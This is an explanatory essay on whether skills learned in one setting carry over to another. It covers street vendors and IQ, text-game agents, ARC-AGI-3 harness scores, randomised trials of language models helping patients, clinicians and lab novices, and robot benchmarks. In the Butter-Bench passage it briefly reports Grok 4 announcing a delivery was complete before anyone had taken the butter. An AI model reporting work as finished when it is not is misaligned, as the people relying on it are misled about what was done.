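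*Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reports that the 14 men who did best, the experts, had an average IQ of 100.8, while the other 16 averaged 99.3 and the population average is 100. Yet the experts' reasoning was more complex. They let one fact change the importance of another instead of simply adding up points for speed and past wins. For example, a slow time might count for less if the horse had been stuck behind others. Ceci and Liker concluded that this complex reasoning had nothing to do with IQ.

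Two other researchers, Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry, reanalysed the data. Among the experts, those with higher IQs tended to be better at picking the top horse, with a correlation of 0.35. Among the non-experts, the correlation was −0.25. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls perfectly as the other rises.) But there were only 14 experts and 16 non-experts, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about −0.2 to 0.7 for the experts and from about −0.7 to 0.3 for the non-experts. The intervals overlap and both include zero, so these correlations give little support to either side.

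The racetrack study also doesn't quite move a person from one setting to another, because an IQ test changes the problems as well as the setting. Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn addressed this in a follow-up, *A day at the stock market*, which reports that complex reasoning of the kind found at the racetrack doesn't transfer to an unfamiliar situation until somebody points out the similarities. This is more encouraging than the Indian result, where hints didn't help.

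### Does general ability predict performance anyway?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use g to mean the general ability that seems to lie behind this. Linda Gottfredson argued in *Why g Matters* (1997) that g is useful in practically every job, and more useful in complicated jobs than in simple ones. On this view, studies of vendors and gamblers pick out narrow skills that people have practised for years. Across hundreds of occupations, a general test predicts who will do well.

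Hambrick and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.50 between ability tests and performance in job training, and find that the tests still predict job performance even after long experience. They consider the evidence on chess, music and sport much less clear. In chess, the average correlation between ability and skill was 0.22 across 19 studies. In a study of pianists, practice accounted for 45% of the differences in sight-reading, and working memory capacity accounted for another 7%. *Experts are born, then made* (Wai, 2014) argues from long-term data that ability matters in the development of expertise.

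To see what such correlations mean, suppose we pick two people at random and bet that the one with the higher test score will do better. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the probability of winning the bet is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. With r = 0.50, we would win 67% of the time, and with r = 0.22, 57%. A guess would win 50%. Even the higher figure may be optimistic for performance on the job, as opposed to training. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had corrected their data too generously, and lowered the best-known estimate for job performance from 0.51 to 0.31, which would win the bet 60% of the time. That is still useful to an employer who hires thousands of people.

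Gottfredson's reply works well against the claim that general ability is a myth or matters only in school, but it doesn't conflict with the street arithmetic findings. Suppose three vendors score 99%, 98% and 97% at the stall and 60%, 40% and 20% on paper. The correlation between the two settings is 1, yet the average falls by 58 points. A correlation compares people's positions relative to one another, so it doesn't show how well any of them will do in a new setting.

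The reversal between the market children and the schoolchildren is harder to fit into a single scale. Gottfredson's answer is that the two groups had practised different things, and that if both practised the same things for the same time, the children with higher ability would probably learn faster. Her answer is much closer to François Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning than to the idea that a clever person can do everything.

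The reply is also about people, who nearly all grow up handling objects, talking and moving about. A text-only system lacks that experience, so the job studies give no reason to expect a language model with excellent exam results to also do well in a warehouse.

### From a text game to a simulated house

Mohit Shridhar and colleagues (2020) built ALFWorld, which presents the same household tasks in a text game and in a simulated house. In the text game, the agent reads that there is a fridge in the kitchen, types a command such as "open fridge", and reads what is inside. In the simulated house, the agent sees a three-dimensional room through a camera and has to move around in it. The tasks include putting a clean plate on a table, heating a potato in the microwave, and looking at an object under a lamp.

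Their agent, BUTLER, has a planner, a vision system and a controller. The planner reads text and writes commands. It learned only in the text game, by imitating a program that already knew how to solve the tasks. When Shridhar and colleagues moved BUTLER to the simulated house, they left the planner unchanged and added the other two parts, which let it keep working only with text. The vision system recognises objects and describes the view in sentences like the ones in the game, and the controller turns commands such as "go to fridge" into a series of movements.

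The researchers also ran BUTLER with perfect vision and perfect navigation, using the simulator's records, to find out what went wrong after the move. The table shows how often BUTLER completed its tasks.

| Setting | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| Simulated house, perfect vision and navigation | 37% | 26% |
| Simulated house, BUTLER's own vision and controller | 19% | 10% |

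In new rooms, BUTLER failed 65 tasks out of 100 while everything was still text, so the largest source of failure was planning, not the move out of the text game. Moving to the simulated house added 9 failures, because the house has complications that the game leaves out, such as objects that don't fit where the agent wants to put them. Imperfect vision and navigation added another 16, about two thirds of the 25 failures that came with the move.

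This is good evidence that some of what a system learns in text is useful outside it. Shridhar and colleagues found that training in the text game led to better results in unfamiliar rooms than training only in the simulated house, apparently because the text left out distracting detail. Training in the text game was also much faster. But the game described the same kind of house, with the same objects and commands. A person had also made sure that each sentence matched something in the simulator, and ordinary writing doesn't match real houses nearly as closely.

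The planning scores are out of date. In *ReAct*, Shunyu Yao and colleagues (2022) got a large language model to complete 71% of the tasks in the text version with only a few worked examples. That removes much of the biggest loss, but it doesn't test perception, because the model acted only in the text game. The simulated house also simplifies the handling of objects. When the agent picks up a potato, the potato attaches to the agent, so the results don't show whether a robot could hold one.

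### The same puzzle in digits and in colours

Many current models accept images, so researchers can give a single model the same problem as text and as an image without adding parts to it. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) with 480 puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC, each built around a simple idea such as "inside" or "on top of". The models received the coloured grids either as rows of digits or as pictures, and had to give both the final grid and the rule in words.

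Some models produced the right grid about as often as people did when the grids were presented as digits, but their accuracy fell sharply when the grids were presented as pictures. Someone who saw only the text scores would conclude that the models reasoned like people, and someone who saw only the picture scores would conclude that they couldn't reason about shapes.

The rules stated in words suggest that both conclusions are mistaken. With digits, the models often gave a rule that fit the examples but missed the idea behind the puzzle, much more often than people did. With pictures, a fair share of their rules were right even though the final grid was wrong. The final grids therefore understated the models' reasoning with pictures and slightly overstated it with digits. As with BUTLER, a system can know what to do but fail to read the scene or carry out the steps.

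The models in that study are now more than a year old, and newer ones are better with images, but the choice of form still matters. In ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions, people see coloured pictures while models get each frame as text, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). People and models are therefore scored on the same games through different interfaces.

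### One model in two harnesses

The clearest recent example of a change of setting is ARC Prize's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3. The same model playing the same games scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differed. In the Standard harness, the model can carry written notes from move to move and has to choose what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction, compresses the record when it gets too long.

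This kind of memory matters a great deal in a game whose rules the player has to discover. In July, OpenAI had noticed that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was losing its private reasoning because ARC Prize's harness discarded it after every action. The model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

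The two headline figures for Astra also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize published the full set of results, so we can compare figures at the same effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
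| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness affects Astra's score more than reasoning effort does. Astra scores higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000, than the Standard run that scored 62.7%, which cost about $26,000.

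ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. If only one model has its maker's memory features, those features could account for a difference in scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. ARC Prize also thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface.

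There is something to be said on OpenAI's side, and it is very close to what Connor Leahy said about GPT-3. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and sells them that way, so the Standard harness tests Astra in conditions that it wasn't built for. An identical interface isn't equally familiar to every model. Nor is it closer to what people get, since a person playing the game doesn't lose her train of thought after every move. (She also had no notepad, which the Standard harness in effect provides.)

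Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, has largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings fair if all customers can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test. He admits that comparisons are less equal when settings differ between companies, but finds this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

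An earlier test shows why he draws the line there. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness they had built by hand for one ARC-AGI-3 game, and The Decoder reports that the model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the skill evidently came from the people who wrote the harness. By contrast, Astra's Provider Adapter stores what the model has worked out without supplying any ideas about the game.

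The Provider Adapter figure is more useful to a customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's features, while the Standard harness figure suits someone comparing models from several companies. The 37 points above 62.7% also reflect Astra's ability, because Astra worked out the rules in both harnesses. The result fits the view that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, but it fits the ordinary view equally well, since memory is useful and a test that takes some of it away is harder.

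Astra also learned quickly. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished them, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI, because the games are small, always respond to an action in the same way, and have fixed goals, unlike the real world.

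### What else changes with the setting

A researcher who moves someone to a new setting almost always changes several things at once. Practice is the hardest of these to separate, because the market children had made thousands of sales and the schoolchildren had done thousands of written sums. For models, practice can come from training on similar problems. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model scored 30.2%, up from a previous record of 7.8%. But it improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common rules before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less usual way. This looks like the effect of practice with the type of game, although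 nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training included.

One advantage of using models as subjects is that a tester can start a fresh copy for each setting, with no memory of the other. A child who has spent ten minutes selling onions may be tired or bored when the school test begins, and in Kolkata the sales always had to come first because the researchers were pretending to be customers.

Motivation is a common worry with people, because a vendor loses money by giving the wrong change but nothing by getting a test sum wrong. The Indian team dealt with this fairly well by paying for correct answers in Delhi and offering some schoolchildren tokens for gifts. Neither incentive had a clear effect. A model has no obvious counterpart to boredom, but the reasoning effort setting, which the tester chooses, has a somewhat similar influence. In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from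 17.5% to 62.7% with that setting, and was oddly lower at low effort than at none.

The interface is part of the setting, but it can also obscure the ability a tester wants to measure. When a model does worse with pictures, or without access to its earlier reasoning, its score depends on both how well it receives and stores information and how well it thinks. Asking for the rule as well as the answer, as Beger and colleagues did, helps separate the two.

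Needing a body raises a different sort of problem. The vendors had the same hands and eyes at the stall and in the written test, and Astra never needed any. But a text-only system can't work in a kitchen until someone adds a camera and a way of moving, and the score then measures the whole assembly, as it does in trials with robots. The design depends on keeping the system the same, which is hardest when moving from text into the physical world, the move at issue in the dispute over GPT-3. Shridhar and colleagues had the best remedy available, which was to replace the added parts with perfect ones and see how much the score recovered. They could do this in a simulator by reading every object's position from the program's records, but a real kitchen has no such records.

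## Trials in which written knowledge meets patients and laboratories

A language model can also work in a real room by borrowing somebody's eyes and hands. Researchers have tried this with patients, clinicians and laboratory beginners. They choose a field in which models do well on written tests, then randomly assign some people to use a model for the real task, or a close imitation of it, and others to do without. Nobody could assign Indian children to a market or a classroom, but here chance decides who gets the model, so a clear difference in results is probably the model's doing. (Most of the models in these trials also accept images, so they aren't text-only, but they gave their help mainly in writing.)

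If a model with excellent test scores is little help in practice, it may lack practical knowledge that the test didn't cover. Or it may have the knowledge but fail to help because the user leaves out an important fact, asks the wrong question or ignores good advice. Only a lack of knowledge would be evidence about the limits of learning from text.

### Members of the public with a medical problem

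In a study by Andrew Bean and others, members of the public read medical scenarios and had to say what might be wrong. Some could consult a language model, and a control group could use any source they liked. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, describe a huge loss of accuracy. Models given the scenarios directly were right about 95% of the time, while laypeople using models were right only about 35% of the time, no better than the control group. Breda and colleagues attribute most of the loss to people giving the model incomplete or misleading information.

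A made-up example shows how a good model can lose so much. Suppose people pass on the important facts in 60% of cases, the model then gets 95% of those right, and people accept a right answer 60% of the time. If nobody ever finds the answer alone, the share of right answers is

0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34

A perfect model would raise this only to 0.36. If people passed on the facts in 90% of cases, it would rise to 0.51, with the same model.

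Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested this step on people with real symptoms. They randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. In one version the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. In the other four the chatbot asked questions to get more information, either standard medical questions or ones it chose itself. The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis a participant reported getting from a health professional.

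The four versions that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. Standard questions led to 77.5% accuracy and the chatbot's own questions to 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the versions had the same medical knowledge but different instructions, so the results are good evidence that ordinary conversations leave much of a model's knowledge unused. The main weakness is that only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and nobody checked those reports against medical records.

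The chatbot's suggestions were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who had only the text and couldn't ask their own questions, look at a rash or press on a sore stomach.

Giving a model the facts helps little if its advice is no better than the user's own judgement. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people in Germany whether a patient described to them needed emergency care, needed a doctor or could wait at home. Participants answered once, saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a specialised symptom app, and answered again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not leave anything out.

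ChatGPT's advice had no visible effect on users' accuracy, which was 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, so people can take good advice from a screen. Ada itself solved 19 of the 27 cases, or about 70%, which means its users closed roughly two thirds of the gap between their initial accuracy and the app's.

ChatGPT did worst with minor complaints. After reading its advice, people correctly identified only 8.1% of the cases that needed no doctor, down from 16.3%. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* gives average scores of 58% to 70% for language models at judging urgency, compared with 47% to 62% for laypeople. A model can apparently be excellent at naming a disease but mediocre at judging its urgency, so the advice itself was probably part of the problem in Kopka and colleagues' trial.

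### Clinicians with a model in the background

Someone with medical training can give a model better facts and is more likely to recognise a good answer. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on set cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did.

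The model's knowledge reached these users, but prepared cases are easier to work with than patients. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that medical benchmarks supply complete histories that experts have compiled, and that actors playing patients tell the doctor everything. A real patient may be frightened and only partly able to explain what is wrong.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has hosted two large studies with real patients. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship, see most of the patients there. A tool called AI Consult sends their notes to GPT-4o as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

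NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow box displayed GPT-4o's suggestion that she check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. GPT-4o could suggest the check from the heart rate in the notes, but it couldn't have heard the whoosh.

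In the earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Penda had chosen at random which officers got it. Independent physicians read a sample of the notes without knowing who had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one avoided in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the patients Penda reached in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

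The tool helped much less at first. In the opening weeks, officers in both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached the officers and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Penda adjusted the prompts during that first month, but the model was GPT-4o throughout, so much of the early shortfall came from officers not seeing good advice or not acting on it.

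The newer study mainly measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people because treatment so rarely fails in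 primary care.

Officers also often did not follow the advice in full. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. Clinicians sometimes follow bad advice, too. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics in which 7.8% of encounters produced a harmful recommendation, and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result.

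Participants in Bean's study had no medical training, were not ill themselves, and had to decide what to type. In the Penda studies, a trained clinician examined a real patient, and the model read the notes without being asked a question. This removed several points at which information can be lost, which may be why the model helped somewhat.

The measures also differ. In both Penda studies, the notes improved more clearly than the patients did. A physician who grades notes is grading text, and AI Consult encourages officers to write more, so part of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that the outcomes easiest to trace to the model are often not the ones that matter most to patients, and that deaths and recoveries have many other causes.

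### Beginners in a laboratory

Laboratory work, unlike naming a disease, requires the user to handle materials skillfully. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in which to attempt five biology tasks, with safety training but no instruction in the techniques. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 participants could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had access to the models.

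The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference of one person is no evidence of an effect in either direction.

The trial is also weak evidence that there was no effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they chose after the trial. In that analysis, people with models were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many.

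Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better than those without at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much better ones. There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of models from 2026, so nobody knows whether the result would hold today.

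### What a written laboratory question leaves out

The models in Hong and colleagues' trial did well on written tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores on 350 questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. People averaged 40%, and every model tested did better. OpenAI's o3, which participants in the trial could use, scored highest.

The same document reports weaker results on a test called ProtocolQA. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that each question describes a published laboratory procedure with a mistake introduced, along with the disappointing result, and the model has to work out which step to correct. The original questions are multiple choice. When OpenAI rewrote 108 of them to require a written answer, every model, including o3, scored below the median expert's 42%. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to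 the set of tests that includes ProtocolQA, also replaced multiple choice with open answers and required models to find information in files. Accuracy dropped by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the type of task. Part of the gap between test and laboratory performance therefore shows up in written tests when the right answer is no longer listed as an option.

Even a hard written question can test physical knowledge, such as knowing that a sample needs gentle handling, but not the manual skill of handling it gently.

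A written question also gives the model observations that someone else has already made. If it says that most of the cells died, somebody has looked at the cells and recognised the problem. A beginner might see only a cloudy dish, or not look at all. The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used set of 279 troubleshooting questions, is evidently meant to test observation too, since 172 of the questions need an image. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the text-only questions and warns against treating them as results for the whole test.

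Experts write the questions in these tests, using the correct technical terms and including the relevant details. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask next, or may fail to recognise a wrong answer.

Their trial contains evidence for both explanations of the disappointing result. In one task, which involved analysing DNA sequences, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without them but were right no more often. Here the models lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it. Sequences and lists of materials are text, so this knowledge didn't require a body.

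Other findings suggest that knowledge wasn't reaching the user. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, so the model had no image of what was in front of them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe. Over the weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without models grew more convinced that one would have helped.

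Neither the amount of model use nor the number of images uploaded predicted success in cell culture, so using the models more might not have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners with only the internet succeeded. A lack of manual skill therefore doesn't fully explain the results either.

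To separate the explanations, researchers could give the same model to beginners and to skilled technicians, and have the technicians follow its advice exactly. If the technicians also failed, the advice would be at fault, but if they succeeded where the beginners didn't, the model would have had the necessary knowledge. Robots and software agents that act without a human user avoid the problem of a person ignoring the advice, but the system must then notice what is happening and carry out the work itself.

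## Robots and agents at work

A robot that has to work without human help needs the skills that computers have been worst at. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this problem, now known as Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was comparatively easy to get a computer to play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills at perceiving and moving around.

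Moravec's explanation is that perception and movement have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning for perhaps less than 100,000. The older skills are so refined, and so largely unconscious, that they feel effortless, and people can't describe them well enough for a programmer to copy them. Chess feels hard because it relies on abstract reasoning, which is new to our brains. On this account, the difficulty of copying a human skill should be roughly proportional to how long it has been evolving in animals.

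In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, set out to build machines that only sensed and acted, leaving out everything his colleagues thought of as intelligence. His robots had layers of simple control. The lowest kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a higher one might send it towards something in the distance. The robot didn't need a stored map of the room, because it could always look again. Brooks hoped to add more advanced abilities in roughly the order they had evolved. Language models have developed in nearly the opposite order, starting with text and getting cameras and motors later.

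The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has challenged the paradox. He thinks it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and doesn't predict what will be easy or hard for AI. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding up a shopping bill, or hard for both, such as forecasting next year's share prices, don't make interesting examples. If we leave them out, the remaining tasks are all easy for one side and hard for the other, so we get a paradox whatever the overall pattern is.

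Robots' actual record is also more mixed than Moravec's statement suggests. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch AI, reviews the evidence on 14 tasks. Robots already deliver food in several cities, carry goods around warehouses and inspect underwater structures, but for most jobs that involve handling objects, they are still in the laboratory. Moving around requires less precision, since a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Moravec grouped perception with mobility, but mobility has turned out to be considerably easier than using hands.

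*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, defends the paradox but explains it partly by a shortage of data. The company points out that nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm to clean a greasy pan, so a model can't learn it from the web. The evolutionary explanation attributes the difficulty to how long ago a skill evolved, which can't change. The shortage of data is a more useful explanation because it implies that the difficulty should shrink as companies record more robots at work.

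### Passing the butter

Many robot makers split control of a robot between two programs. A language model decides what to do, and a vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction into joint movements. Researchers at Andon Labs, a company that tries out AI agents in real settings, tested only the language model in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). They chose a robot so simple that it didn't need a VLA, with wheels, a camera and a tray but no arms. The language model gave it commands such as driving forward half a metre, taking a photo, going to a point on the map, or sending someone a message.

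The overall job was to pass the butter in an office. It had five parts:

- finding some packages near the exit
- working out which package held butter (one bag had a snowflake and a note to keep it refrigerated)
- noticing that the person who wanted the butter wasn't at his desk
- waiting until he confirmed that he had taken it
- reaching the kitchen in hops of no more than 4 metres

A sixth task combined these into one delivery, without the limit on hops. Each model tried each task five times. Three people also drove the robot through the tasks, using the same commands on a web page. They did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand.

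| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Identify the butter bag | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Notice the absence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait for confirmation | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in hops | 40% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
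| **Average** | 40% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 95% |

The ranking of the models means very little, because each made 30 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 while Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 11. The gap between models and people is much more reliable, since people succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts. People drove the same robot, so the hardware can't explain the gap. The commands can't easily explain it either, because Sharrock and colleagues designed them to be easy for models, not for people.

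The models failed in several ways. Claude Opus 4.1 spotted the right bag, turned to get a better view, turned too far, lost track of where it was facing and gave up. In the hops to the kitchen, models kept picking points on a straight line to the target, regardless of the walls. Sharrock and colleagues put Claude's 60% on that task down to luck, because after enough failed attempts the robot had drifted round the corner by accident and the kitchen was within reach.

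Other failures had little to do with space. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, and six seconds later it headed back to its charger, before anyone could have taken the butter. An assistant that only handled email could make a similar mistake by closing a request before the customer had replied. So although the robot moved through a real office, Butter-Bench partly measures ordinary social sense, which people often write about.

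Gemini ER 1.5, which Google trained further for reasoning about robots, did no better than the general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be because such training doesn't help with practical tasks, or because Google built ER 1.5 on a smaller model. The difference is also small, at four successes out of 30.

### Closer to the motors

Those models are now more than a year old. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's researchers published in July 2026, reports newer results from language models given several kinds of robot body, most of them simulated. A model either set the movements directly, wrote a program to control them, trained a separate controller, or supervised one that someone else had already trained. The score depended as much on the body and the type of control as on the model.

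Models mostly failed when they controlled robots directly. In simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, they moved a robot arm themselves and finished between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks. The researchers then added a cursor that the model could place on the camera image to find out what object was there and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, the cursor raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the best model overall, from 6% to 32%. The arm and the model were the same, so much of the difficulty had been in judging where things were. A compass reading similarly helped models control a four-legged robot. Most other visual aids, such as colouring the image by depth, made little difference.

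Models are also too slow to control a robot's legs directly. Keeping a legged robot steady takes about 83 commands per second, but the models could produce only one every few seconds, 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model worked out each command. Even with these pauses, no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

Models did much better with the arm when they supervised a VLA, accepting or changing the movements it proposed. On familiar tasks, though, the VLA did even better alone, because the language models kept overruling good suggestions. On three new tasks the researchers invented, the VLA failed alone, but the strongest language models sometimes succeeded with it. What a model has learned from text and pictures seems more useful in unfamiliar situations than in routine ones, at least when another system handles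 the movements.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the camera images with descriptions written by another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions than with the images, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models were evidently using information in the images that the descriptions left out.

Berman and colleagues also tested models on a four-legged robot in their office. No model completed a loop of the corridors with any harness they tried. Some models missed an opening, or turned too far and went back the way they had come. In another trial, the target was a table, and Grok 4.1 Fast charged at the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot. These were informal runs without a human driver for comparison, so they are weaker evidence than Butter-Bench about where the fault lies.

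### Robots that learn from movement

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are trained on recordings of robots moving, usually starting from a model already trained on text and images. The developers of these models report most of the results themselves, so it matters who chose the task and under what conditions the robot did it.

Physical Intelligence's most interesting test used tasks chosen by someone else. The roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores that he expected to be extremely hard for robots, such as using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. Physical Intelligence trained its latest model, π0.6, further on each chore, using less than nine hours of recordings for most of them. By the company's own figures, the robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and got 72% of the way through the chores.

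The company then gave the same kind of extra training to an ordinary vision-language model, one that had learned from text and images but not from large amounts of robot data. The model never completed a chore and on average got only 9% of the way through. This comparison is a much better test than a video of a robot making a sandwich. It supports the view that the web doesn't contain what a robot needs to know about movement, and that a few hours of practice can't make up for the gap. The result would be more convincing if someone outside the company repeated the experiment.

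Some of the failures were caused by the robot's hardware rather than by a model. One of Holson's hardest chores was to turn a dress shirt right side out and hang it up, and the robot couldn't do it because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. The robot also couldn't peel an orange until the researchers gave it a metal tool, which broke Holson's rules. A score of zero on the shirt would be correct for the whole robot but couldn't be used to judge π0.6.

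Rivière and Denain add that the robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. They found that most demonstrations similarly show a robot doing one task in one place after special training, and that nobody has checked whether it could handle another lock or another kitchen.

Laundry shows the difference fairly well:

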